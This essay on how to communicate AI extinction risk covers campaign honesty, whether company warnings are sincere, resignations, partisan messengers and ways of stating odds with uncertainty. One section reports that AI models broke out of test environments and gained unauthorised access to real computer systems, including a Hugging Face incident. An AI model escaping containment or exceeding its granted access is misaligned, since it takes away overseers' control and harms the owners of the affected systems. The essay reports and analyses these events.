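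A speech about AI and jobs can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Jobs are a good place to begin when they matter to the audience. But if the speaker thinks AI may cause human extinction, the audience will leave with a much milder picture of the danger than the speaker has.

Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication*, argues that openness does not always serve an audience. People may hold mistaken ideas about how science works, so learning how scientists really behave could make them distrust reliable findings. Campaigners could similarly argue that an audience might be put off to learn that a group had tested its slogans, even if the group believed every word and only wanted to know which was clearest.

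This is a good objection to judging messages only by how people would react. A better version of the condition is that a well-informed listener would have no fair complaint. But this version makes it easier for speakers to deceive themselves, since anyone with something to hide can decide that the public wouldn't understand. John's argument also concerns scientists reporting well-supported findings, whereas experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause extinction. A campaigner therefore has a weaker claim to know what the audience is better off not hearing.

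A union organiser who fears both mass unemployment and extinction might open a meeting with job losses because her members already know about those. If they asked why, she could tell them, and nobody could fairly complain. It is harder to tell whether she really cares about both, because almost anyone worried about extinction would also prefer people to keep their jobs. One check is to ask whether she would still support the same job protections if she learned that AI could never cause extinction. If she would, jobs are one of her real reasons and she can campaign on them.

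ControlAI has faced a version of this question about its past campaign against deepfakes. In the discussion of the February 2026 essay, one commenter guessed that the group's real motive was to slow AI down, and offered to argue that without the risk of extinction, strict regulation of AI because of deepfakes would do more harm than good. The campaign's originator denied that it had misled anyone. The essay lists the campaign among the group's early, less direct work and presents its later openness about extinction as an improvement. Outsiders can't verify the motive, so a group that has run an indirect campaign may find it hard to show that it was honest.

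A second speaker fears only extinction but tells parents that chatbots are the problem, because a survey found that talking about children works better. The message would stop working if the speaker admitted, "I talked about your children because you wouldn't have listened to what I really think," so it fails the publicity condition. The parents have a fair complaint even if everything they heard was true. They may give money or time to a campaign whose leaders will lose interest once chatbots are safe for teenagers, or will oppose a compromise that the parents would have welcomed. They also never hear the warning that the speaker believes their lives depend on.

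Campaigners who lead with jobs and children when their worry is extinction can be exposed, because opponents can read published message tests too. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng told readers about a British study that had tested alarming messages and found that extinction largely failed to motivate people to act, while jobs and harm to children succeeded. He warned readers to expect a flood of such arguments and to ask whether the people making them were consistent. Warnings like his may also bring suspicion on parents' groups that have never thought about extinction.

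A third speaker says at the start: "I'll start with chatbots and your children, then turn to what worries me most, which is that AI could kill everyone." She has disclosed her reason for starting with children, so she satisfies the condition almost automatically. She may lose some listeners at the word "kill", but those who stay know what they are being asked to support. She still has to keep the promise, because if she spends 40 minutes on chatbots and 30 seconds on extinction, her audience has little chance to consider what worries her most.

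A speaker can honestly leave out extinction if the omission wouldn't reasonably lead the audience to believe something false. A researcher testifying on a bill about chatbots can stick to chatbots, because nobody will assume that chatbots are the researcher's greatest fear. But a fundraising letter that says "AI is coming for your job" is misleading if the money goes towards preventing extinction, because readers will assume that it goes towards protecting jobs.

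An experiment could test whether campaigners lose support or trust by disclosing their main fear. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a message about jobs, the same message with a sentence saying that its writer fears extinction most, or no message, then compare support for regulation and trust in the writer. If the added sentence barely reduced either, campaigners would have no excuse for leaving it out. If it reduced them a lot, the shorter message would have worked partly because readers didn't know the writer's main fear.

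### Would laws against near-term harms prevent a catastrophe?

Even an honest campaign on near-term harms could win the laws it asks for without reducing the risk of extinction, so much depends on which laws those are. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy may stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots, which could calm the public without giving regulators new powers. They also fear that industry could dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

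| Law | Near-term benefit | Effect on loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Keeps children away from harmful products | None |
| Retraining and job protection | Helps workers who lose out to AI | None |
| Liability | Victims can sue | Deters smaller accidents, but nobody can sue after extinction |
| Testing before release | Catches chatbots that encourage self-harm | Useful if testers also look for dangerous abilities, but misses systems that companies use only internally |
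| Audits and incident reports | Expose careless companies | Could reveal near misses while there is time to act |

Campaigning on jobs most naturally leads to retraining and job protection, which do nothing about loss of control. Campaigning on children could produce only age limits, but it has a better chance of leading to liability, testing and audits, because a child's death makes people ask how the company tested its product.

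*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After the schoolgirl Molly Russell died, a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and public attention moved from bad content to how companies designed their platforms. The resulting law gave a regulator broad powers, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The law has survived legal challenges and a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, which the essay attributes to public support for child safety. But while the law has expanded from one kind of online harm to others, it has not produced controls on the most powerful AI systems.

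American laws are also ambiguous evidence. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that makes leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York followed with a safety law for advanced AI, and Illinois added annual independent audits in July 2026. These laws show that legislators will act on catastrophic risk. But SB 53 addresses that risk by name and did not grow out of the chatbot law, so it supports speaking openly about catastrophe at least as well as starting with children. The essay concedes that the step from near-term harms to controls on advanced AI is "unproven", and that the new state laws don't require independent evaluation before a model's release.

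Whether such laws are enough depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to govern AI in which only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that will see audits as nearly worthless unless they lead to a halt. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and that smaller accidents would probably come first, can reasonably expect audits to remove much of the danger.

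The choice between campaigns can be put as a comparison. Let p be the chance that a near-term campaign wins its law and r the share of catastrophic risk that the law would remove. Let P and R be the same quantities for a campaign that asks openly for a halt. The near-term campaign reduces the risk more if

pr > PR, which means r > PR / p

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the near-term campaign has a 40% chance of success and the campaign for a halt has a 2% chance, but a halt would remove half the risk. The near-term law is then the better choice only if it removes more than (0.02 × 0.5) / 0.4, or 2.5%, of the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think the chance of winning a halt is very small because the public won't mobilise around extinction. MIRI thinks near-term laws would remove almost none of the risk because compromises won't stop a superintelligence. They disagree mostly about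 these two numbers, and polls about which message people prefer provide little evidence about either.

The campaigns affect each other, though the comparison treats them as independent. Parents who learn about AI through chatbots may become more willing to consider a halt, or they may feel that the government has dealt with AI once a chatbot law passes. Campaigners can make the second outcome less likely by asking for testing and audits from the start and telling parents which other dangers these are meant to address.

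## Who is believed when the companies building AI also warn of it?

A campaigner can calm suspicion by saying openly what worries them most. This works less well for the people who build AI, because they clearly also have something to sell. Still, about half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned of extinction. It is hard to suspect people of a sales motive if they gave something up to speak or never worked for the companies, though a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

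### The charge that warnings sell the product

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes the commercial argument most fully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Serazio argues that because AI is extremely expensive to build and its business model is unproven, the investment pays off only if people use AI in nearly everything they do. They will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily capable, and a warning that it could wipe out civilisation suggests that it can also handle everyday tasks such as answering email.

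Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whatever the speaker intends, and he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so evidence of good faith doesn't refute his charge. But this also makes the charge less damaging. Any true warning about a powerful product makes the product sound powerful, so listeners can't judge from a warning's sales value whether the danger is real.

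The science writer Philip Ball puts more of the blame on journalists. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that the best-known insiders who spoke out that month were sincere, but objects that interviewers let them make enormous claims without asking for their reasoning. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years, so reporters assume the people making the technology must know best.

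American officials have mostly made a different accusation, that the companies use fear to get favourable regulation. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI "czar". He left that post in March 2026 but still chairs the president's council of science advisers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together, and said some forms of cooperation would need an exemption from antitrust law. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down, but accused them of wanting the law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that lets people sue over harmful products.

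This accusation is easier to check than Serazio's because the companies' requests are public. An antitrust exemption could plainly help companies that already dominate the market, but Amodei also proposed outside inspection, which is less obviously a favour to them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that Anthropic promised to have independent evaluators permanently in its offices and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as its preferred partner. Sacks questioned METR's independence, but listeners can reasonably question his motives too, since he advises an administration keen to beat China in AI.

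### Fears that came before the companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, gives the fullest reply. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed superintelligence destroying humanity. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate on safety, which is close to what he proposed in 2026.

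So Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Anthropic's products. He could still choose when to voice it, and how loudly, with the company's interests in mind. There is also an innocent reason why founders are often alarmed. Someone who believed in 2013 that AI would become immensely powerful had reason both to fear it and to start a company.

Alexander also cites people with no company to promote. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, isn't worried, but he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.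 Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he has an AI company should discount LeCun's view for the same reason.

The survey is a good answer to the claim that companies made up the danger. It is a weaker answer to Ball, who doubts that expertise in building AI helps anyone forecast what AI will do to humanity. Academics without shares in Anthropic still work in the same field as its staff, read the same papers, and may make the same mistakes.

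Alexander's last argument is that such a corporate plot would be stupid, and events give him some support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies were already in "full panic" about public dislike of AI and data centres when the September warnings spread. In May, Axios (2026) had reported that executives' own predictions of job losses were feeding Americans' apprehension. If the warnings are advertisements, they seem to be failing with the public, though claims that frighten voters may still impress investors or corporate customers.

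One way to separate the two explanations is to look for warnings that would also hurt the company with investors. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Fortune in September that he would have no problem telling investors about safety measures that had lost them money. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because of concerns about the safety of its latest models. Kahn reports that Altman hinted at a commercial reason too, that the business wasn't ready.

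### A resignation and a number

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that their staff sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt.

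The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon had also said that researchers who saw the danger kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

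Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. His refusal to sign an agreement not to criticise the company could have cost him $2 million.

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because insincere people seldom make one. In terms of odds,

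odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a sincere person would do this / chance that an insincere person would)

Suppose a listener initially thinks a speaker is as likely to be sincere as not. If 60% of sincere executives would issue a public warning, and 40% of insincere ones would do the same for commercial benefit, a sincere executive is 1.5 times as likely to warn, and the listener should be 60% sure that an executive who warns is sincere. If 2% of sincerely alarmed employees would resign just before their shares vested, but only 0.1% of the others would, an alarmed employee is 20 times as likely to resign, and the listener should be about 95% sure that one who does is sincere. These numbers are invented, but they show why a resignation can be more convincing than a speech by someone far more famous.

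The calculation fails if somebody secretly compensated Coxon for his loss. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation had been "orchestrated", which implies something of the kind. But a staged resignation would be an odd way to promote Coxon's employer, because he told people it was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger kept his job and made no comparable sacrifice. His estimate could be read as a boast about AI's power, but it is hard to see how a company would benefit from its head of alignment saying it had no plan.

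Their positions at Anthropic let Coxon and Hubinger describe how the company worked. Coxon could also report what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger, one of those colleagues, confirmed it. But working at Anthropic helps them forecast whether AI will kill everyone only if staff have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Ball complains that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident. Anyone who followed the news could have cited that incident. Ball also says nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

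### How people received them

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Better-known people had been saying much the same for years. Kahn attributes the difference partly to coverage of the Hugging Face incident and other "rogue AI" episodes, and partly to people's own experience of using AI agents. The companies' planned share sales probably added to the interest. On this account, timing mattered more than the messenger, and a campaigner who hired a resigning researcher to repeat the warning in a quieter month might reach fewer people.

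Politicians soon took sides. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On the right, Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, pointed out in her headline that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and soon called the fear a hoax, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic."

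The companies' leaders took the opposite line. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan under which Anthropic would go on building AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed his call to slow down. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but it also raised the question of why they don't stop. Their usual answer is that a less careful competitor would take the lead. That may be true, but listeners can't check it, and someone who simply wanted to keep building would say the same. An executive who publicly commits to stopping if named rivals also stop would be easier to believe, because people could see whether the executive kept the promise.

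It is unclear how many people changed their minds because of this. In Politico's poll, taken within a week of Coxon's posts, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. But 53% had already told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. The ten-point gap can't be credited to Coxon, because the questions were worded differently and YouGov's was harder to agree with. He made the subject news, but many people who read his posts probably agreed with him already.

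### Believing the warning without trusting the company

Politico's question about AI leaders measures one part of trust, whether people think the leaders believe what they say. Someone can think Amodei is sincere and still not trust him to protect the public, just as a patient can believe a surgeon's warning that an operation is risky and still want a different surgeon.

Many Americans seem to take this view, judging by the few other figures available. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in February that most voters don't trust business on AI and don't trust either party to handle it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People might want such standards even for an industry they trust, so this doesn't directly measure distrust. But 86% is far more than the half who think the leaders mean what they say, so many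 people who suspect the warnings are marketing must also want the standards.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of those surveyed, 29% agreed and 42% disagreed that generative AI systems, such as chatbots, are designed to operate in the public's best interest. The survey also found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

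The same survey suggests that most people's worry about AI doesn't come from what scientists say. Eom and colleagues sorted respondents by how much authority they grant to science, using a measure that combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Among those who granted science the least authority, 53% called AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of those who granted it the most. The measure itself may explain part of this gap, since people who doubt that technology benefits society will naturally find AI risky. Still, people who distrust scientists are not especially complacent about AI. A campaigner may reach them better by starting from the concerns they already have than from a list of eminent signatories.

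European shoppers distrusted the biotechnology industry when it praised GM food. An AI company that warns about its own product, by contrast, is speaking partly against its interest, which ought to make its warnings more believable. Yet in focus groups, liberals found company leaders' warnings fairly convincing while conservatives were unmoved, so any gain in trust may depend on the audience.

### Messengers with visible politics

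Campaigners who want to avoid the companies' conflict of interest can turn to scientists, politicians or religious leaders, but the audience may see them as belonging to one side. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) measured what scientists lose by revealing their politics. They studied nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

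They then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics, whose political leanings were based on real tweets. The profiles also varied in seniority, gender and university rank, among other things. Respondents rated how credible each academic was and whether they would want to read the academic's opinions. The experiment was repeated with another 2,000 Americans.

| Academic's apparent politics | Credibility, compared with a neutral academic | Willingness to read their opinions |
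|---|---|---|
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

Academics who showed their politics lost trust mostly among people on the other side. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning academics about the same but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican academics, trusted the most conservative ones somewhat less, and trusted Democratic-leaning ones less still. A Democratic-leaning scientist therefore gained almost nothing among allies by showing her politics and lost credibility with everyone else, while a moderate Republican could gain a little with a Republican audience.

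Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, found that trust in scientists can reverse depending on their perceived politics. They asked 199 Americans to imagine scientists at a research institute, described to some as liberal and to others as conservative. More conservative participants trusted the scientists less when the institute was liberal and more when it was conservative. The match between the participant's politics and the institute's explained a further 28% of the variation in how honest and well-meaning people thought the scientists were, and 23% of the variation in how competent they seemed. So conservatives don't seem to distrust science as such. In a second study, 1,000 Americans placed 20 academic disciplines on a political scale, and on average they saw none as clearly conservative.

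These studies describe invented people whom the respondents would never meet again, and Alabrese and colleagues didn't include AI among their political topics. Their results don't mean scientists should never propose a policy. Alabrese and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost hardly any credibility by advocating policies, except when they supported nuclear power. A researcher can probably call for a pause in AI development without losing much credibility, as long as the audience doesn't hear it as a party's position.

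That condition may not last. Since 2023, YouGov has found growing fear of extinction among liberals and almost no change among conservatives. Sanders is sponsoring a ban on superintelligence and Trump calls the danger a hoax, so a warning about extinction could become a sign of which party someone votes for. In a further test with invented economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that sharing research on a politically charged topic was enough to lower an economist's credibility among people whose politics it contradicted. If AI becomes that kind of topic, even scientists who never mention a party will lose credibility with some of their audience.

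Partisan messengers are therefore most useful within their own side. Sanders can bring the warning to people who already trust him, and Steve Bannon can do the same on the right. If either becomes the public face of the cause, it will lose support on the other side. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence reduced this problem by including signatories from both sides, though the signatures don't show how ordinary voters reacted.

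Pope Leo XIV devoted his 2026 encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to protecting human beings in the age of AI. People expect a pope to take moral positions, so he is unlikely to lose credibility as a chemist does by tweeting about abortion. He can speak with authority to Catholics about whether anyone has the right to gamble with human life. But he is no better able than his listeners to judge whether AI could end it, so he has to rely on scientists for that. If people trust those they feel similar to, as Altenmüller and colleagues suggest, his words may also carry less weight outside his church.

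A campaigner who quotes the encyclical to Catholics should quote it on the moral question, because it expresses concern for human dignity but does not forecast extinction. A parishioner who looked up the text and found it milder than the campaigner had implied would have reason to distrust both the campaigner and the encyclical.

### When companies report their own models' misconduct

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. In the vaccine experiments, Danes and Americans trusted health authorities more when the authorities openly described a vaccine's drawbacks. If those results are a guide, admissions like these should raise trust.

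But a vaccine's side effect makes the vaccine look worse, whereas a model that breaks into another company's computers looks impressively capable as well as dangerous. A sceptic who thinks warnings are advertisements can see the disclosure of such a break-in as more advertising, so it matters how the company describes the event. Ball reports that, in the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She thinks the model wasn't out of control, because staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

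A company that says "our model escaped" makes its model sound powerful. Listeners have more reason to trust a company that admits, when it is true, that it failed to secure and monitor the model, because that admission makes the company look careless and is poor marketing. Ball objects that OpenAI's commissioned report on the incident described the agents in workplace terms such as "coordinators" and "recruiters", and that such wording draws attention away from the people responsible. A company could avoid this objection by stating who set up the test, which instructions the model received, and which of the company's own decisions allowed the break-in.

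The disclosures probably made people more worried about AI, but that doesn't mean they built trust in the companies. The Hugging Face story alarmed focus groups, and Kahn credits it with preparing the public for Coxon. Politico asked about the leaders' sincerity only after the incidents, so its figures can't show whether the disclosures made the leaders seem more or less sincere.

Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment. One group would read a company's account of an incident that blamed the model, a second would read the company admitting its mistakes, a third would read a journalist's report of the same facts, and a control group would read nothing. Everyone would then rate the danger of AI, the company's honesty and its competence separately. Admitting carelessness might well make a company seem more honest but less competent, and a single question about trust would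 hide that by averaging the two.

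## How should the odds and timing of an AI catastrophe be stated?

Even a speaker everyone thinks is sincere has to decide what odds and dates to give. Experiments on communicating uncertainty suggest that giving a number with a range reduces trust less than saying vaguely that nobody can be sure. But those experiments used figures such as the unemployment rate, which statisticians can estimate from data, and nobody has data on human extinction. Anyone who gives odds of extinction also needs to explain where those odds came from and what would change them.

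### Why experts' numbers are so far apart

Estimates of the risk range from almost none to near certainty. Yann LeCun isn't worried, while Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 16.2%. The median was 5%, because a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. In the 2024 survey more than half gave 10% or more, though answers to such questions depend a good deal on the wording.

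Researchers agree more about what to do than about the odds. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of those questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People who give very different odds can still agree on that.

Nobody can settle who is right by checking past forecasts. A weather forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain can look back over 100 such days and count the wet ones, but extinction can happen only once. Anyone alive to check a predicted date for extinction will find that it passed safely, so a speaker who names a year can lose credibility when it passes but can't gain any by being right.

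A speaker can still show how they reached a number. Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for losing control of AI offer one way to do it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI becomes able to undermine human control at 60%, the chance that such a system would tend to do so at 40%, and the chance that people would then give it the opportunity at 40%. Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096

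or about 10%. A colleague who disagrees only about the tendency, and puts it at 2%, gets about 0.5%. Someone who puts all three at 95% gets 86%. These invented figures show how people can end up far apart after disagreeing about one step. If the speaker explains the steps, listeners can see which one they dispute. A bare "10%" tells them only how worried the speaker is.

The odds should also come with a time period. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, a 50% chance this century works out at about 7% per decade. Someone who says "10% this decade" is then more worried about the next ten years than someone who says "50% this century", even though the latter sounds more alarmed. Hubinger gave a period of a decade, but only a lower limit for the odds.

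Finally, listeners need to know what the speaker assumes people will do. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience to suppose that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. An estimate that allows for government intervention would normally be lower. If a speaker leaves this assumption unstated, then lowers the estimate after the warning leads to new laws, the speaker will seem to have exaggerated.

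### Ranges and vague caveats

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust out of 7.

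| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Chance could explain the small gap between the first two rows. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat lowered it by 0.55. The caveat also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range barely lowered it. Doubling the width of the range made little difference. The researchers suggest that a range looks precise, so people are less inclined to take the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

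An October 2019 experiment tested this with readers of a real BBC article, which reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Some readers saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered, trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was about the same for each version, although those who saw the range thought the figure less certain. No version included the vague sentence that had lowered trust online. The BBC test therefore supports using ranges but provides no evidence about caveats, because readers barely notice a word like "estimated".

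Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In the spring of 2020, 10,519 people read that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and adding a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat clearly lowered trust in the people behind the number, by just 0.12 points.

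A second study, of 2,309 British adults, is closer to a warning about AI because it included forecasts. Some participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. They thought the forecast was less certain than a figure for the previous week but trusted it no less, and adding the range didn't detectably reduce their trust.

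Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. They also cite a study in which people who read a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who read a single number. Ranges seem to do little harm to trust on average, but they sometimes lower it, and campaigners shouldn't expect them to raise it.

Replacing numbers with words such as "likely" doesn't solve the problem, because people interpret such words very differently. Their politics can matter too. When the UN's climate panel used phrases like "very likely", readers interpreted them partly according to what they already believed about climate change.

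A bigger difficulty for AI is that the ranges in these experiments came from data, such as the 371 to 1,081 deaths that several models allowed. A range of 1% to 90% for extinction mostly reflects disagreement between people, and audiences dislike that kind of uncertainty most, according to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example that people tend to find a source less credible if it reports that half of experts see a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half deny it than if it reports that experts agree the question is uncertain. The evidence is mixed, since in another study trust rose when outside researchers raised the doubts.

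A speaker can state their own uncertainty separately from everyone else's, but can't honestly present a dispute about AI as if everyone agreed that the answer is uncertain. They could say, "I'd put it at about 10%, and I could defend anything from 3% to 30%. More than half of the researchers surveyed in 2024 said 10% or more, but some people I respect say it's close to zero." Nobody has tested that wording, or any other way of giving the odds of an event that has never happened.

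### Listeners who already agree

Averages can hide the fact that people react in opposite ways. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) looked for such opposite reactions in preregistered experiments on COVID-19 vaccines (600 people) and extreme weather (1,001 people), reported in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*.

In the vaccine experiment, Americans first said how safe they thought the vaccines were. They then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Half of each group also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why. With this design, people who trusted vaccines and people who feared them were equally likely to see evidence that supported their view.

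When the text admitted uncertainty, people whose beliefs fitted the evidence trusted it and its source less, while people whose beliefs conflicted with the evidence trusted both more. The same was true for extreme weather, and for people on both sides of each issue. Dries and colleagues suggest that a caveat makes evidence seem less supportive to people who agree with it and less at odds with the views of people who don't.

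On this account, someone who already fears extinction may trust "about 10%, but the evidence is thin" less than a plain "10%", and a sceptic may trust it more. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they split readers of an article on migration by their views on immigration. But a forecast of human extinction is more controversial than a net migration figure, and Dries and colleagues think the messages in those experiments may not have been controversial enough to reveal the pattern.

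This mostly helps campaigners, because the people they need to win over are the ones who respond well to a caveat. The balanced texts about vaccines and nuclear power also worked best with doubters. But campaigners may be tempted to sound more certain to supporters than to sceptics, which would mean making different claims to the two groups.

### When events contradict the speaker

Admitting uncertainty is more valuable if the speaker later turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, Batteux and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and promised that restrictions would end. In the other, the representative said it was 50% to 70% effective, explained that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and hoped that restrictions might end. Everyone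 then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

After the announcement, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the contradictory research, trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. This happened even though the true figure was also outside the cautious speaker's range.

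The two announcements differed in several ways, so it is unclear whether the range, the explanation or the word "hopefully" caused the effect. The experiment also took place in one sitting.

Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 British adults how safe or how effective an imaginary vaccine was, with or without a range, and later gave them an update at the worst end of that range. The range didn't make people less willing to have the vaccine at the start. After the update, people who had seen a range for its effectiveness were more willing to have it than people who had seen only the single figure, and more likely to say it had performed as expected. The results for safety were in the same direction but weaker, and the researchers didn't measure trust in the speaker.

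Batteux and colleagues describe similar findings in other fields. People who learn of a terrorist attack and then see analysts' earlier forecasts find the analysts more credible and less to blame if the forecasts expressed uncertainty. Investors trust a financial forecaster less after a wrong forecast stated with certainty, though they don't necessarily withdraw their money. In geology, however, studies found no difference between certain and uncertain forecasts after an unlikely event.

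### False alarms

In most of these experiments, things turned out worse than the speaker had said. People who warn of AI catastrophe face the opposite problem, because the next year usually passes without anything terrible happening.

False alarms are a normal result of warning people early enough. Suppose clearing a seaside town costs £1 million and a flood that catches people at home costs £20 million. Clearing the town is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 1/20, or 5%. If officials clear it each time the chance is 10%, the town will stay dry nine times out of ten, but every evacuation will have been the right decision. Residents who were told each time that "the flood will come tonight" would see nine wrong forecasts out of ten, while residents who were told "one chance in ten" should expect nine dry nights in ten.

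There is some evidence that people can use such odds. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Joslyn and LeClerc in which telling people about the uncertainty in weather forecasts led them to take more precautions when needed and fewer when not.

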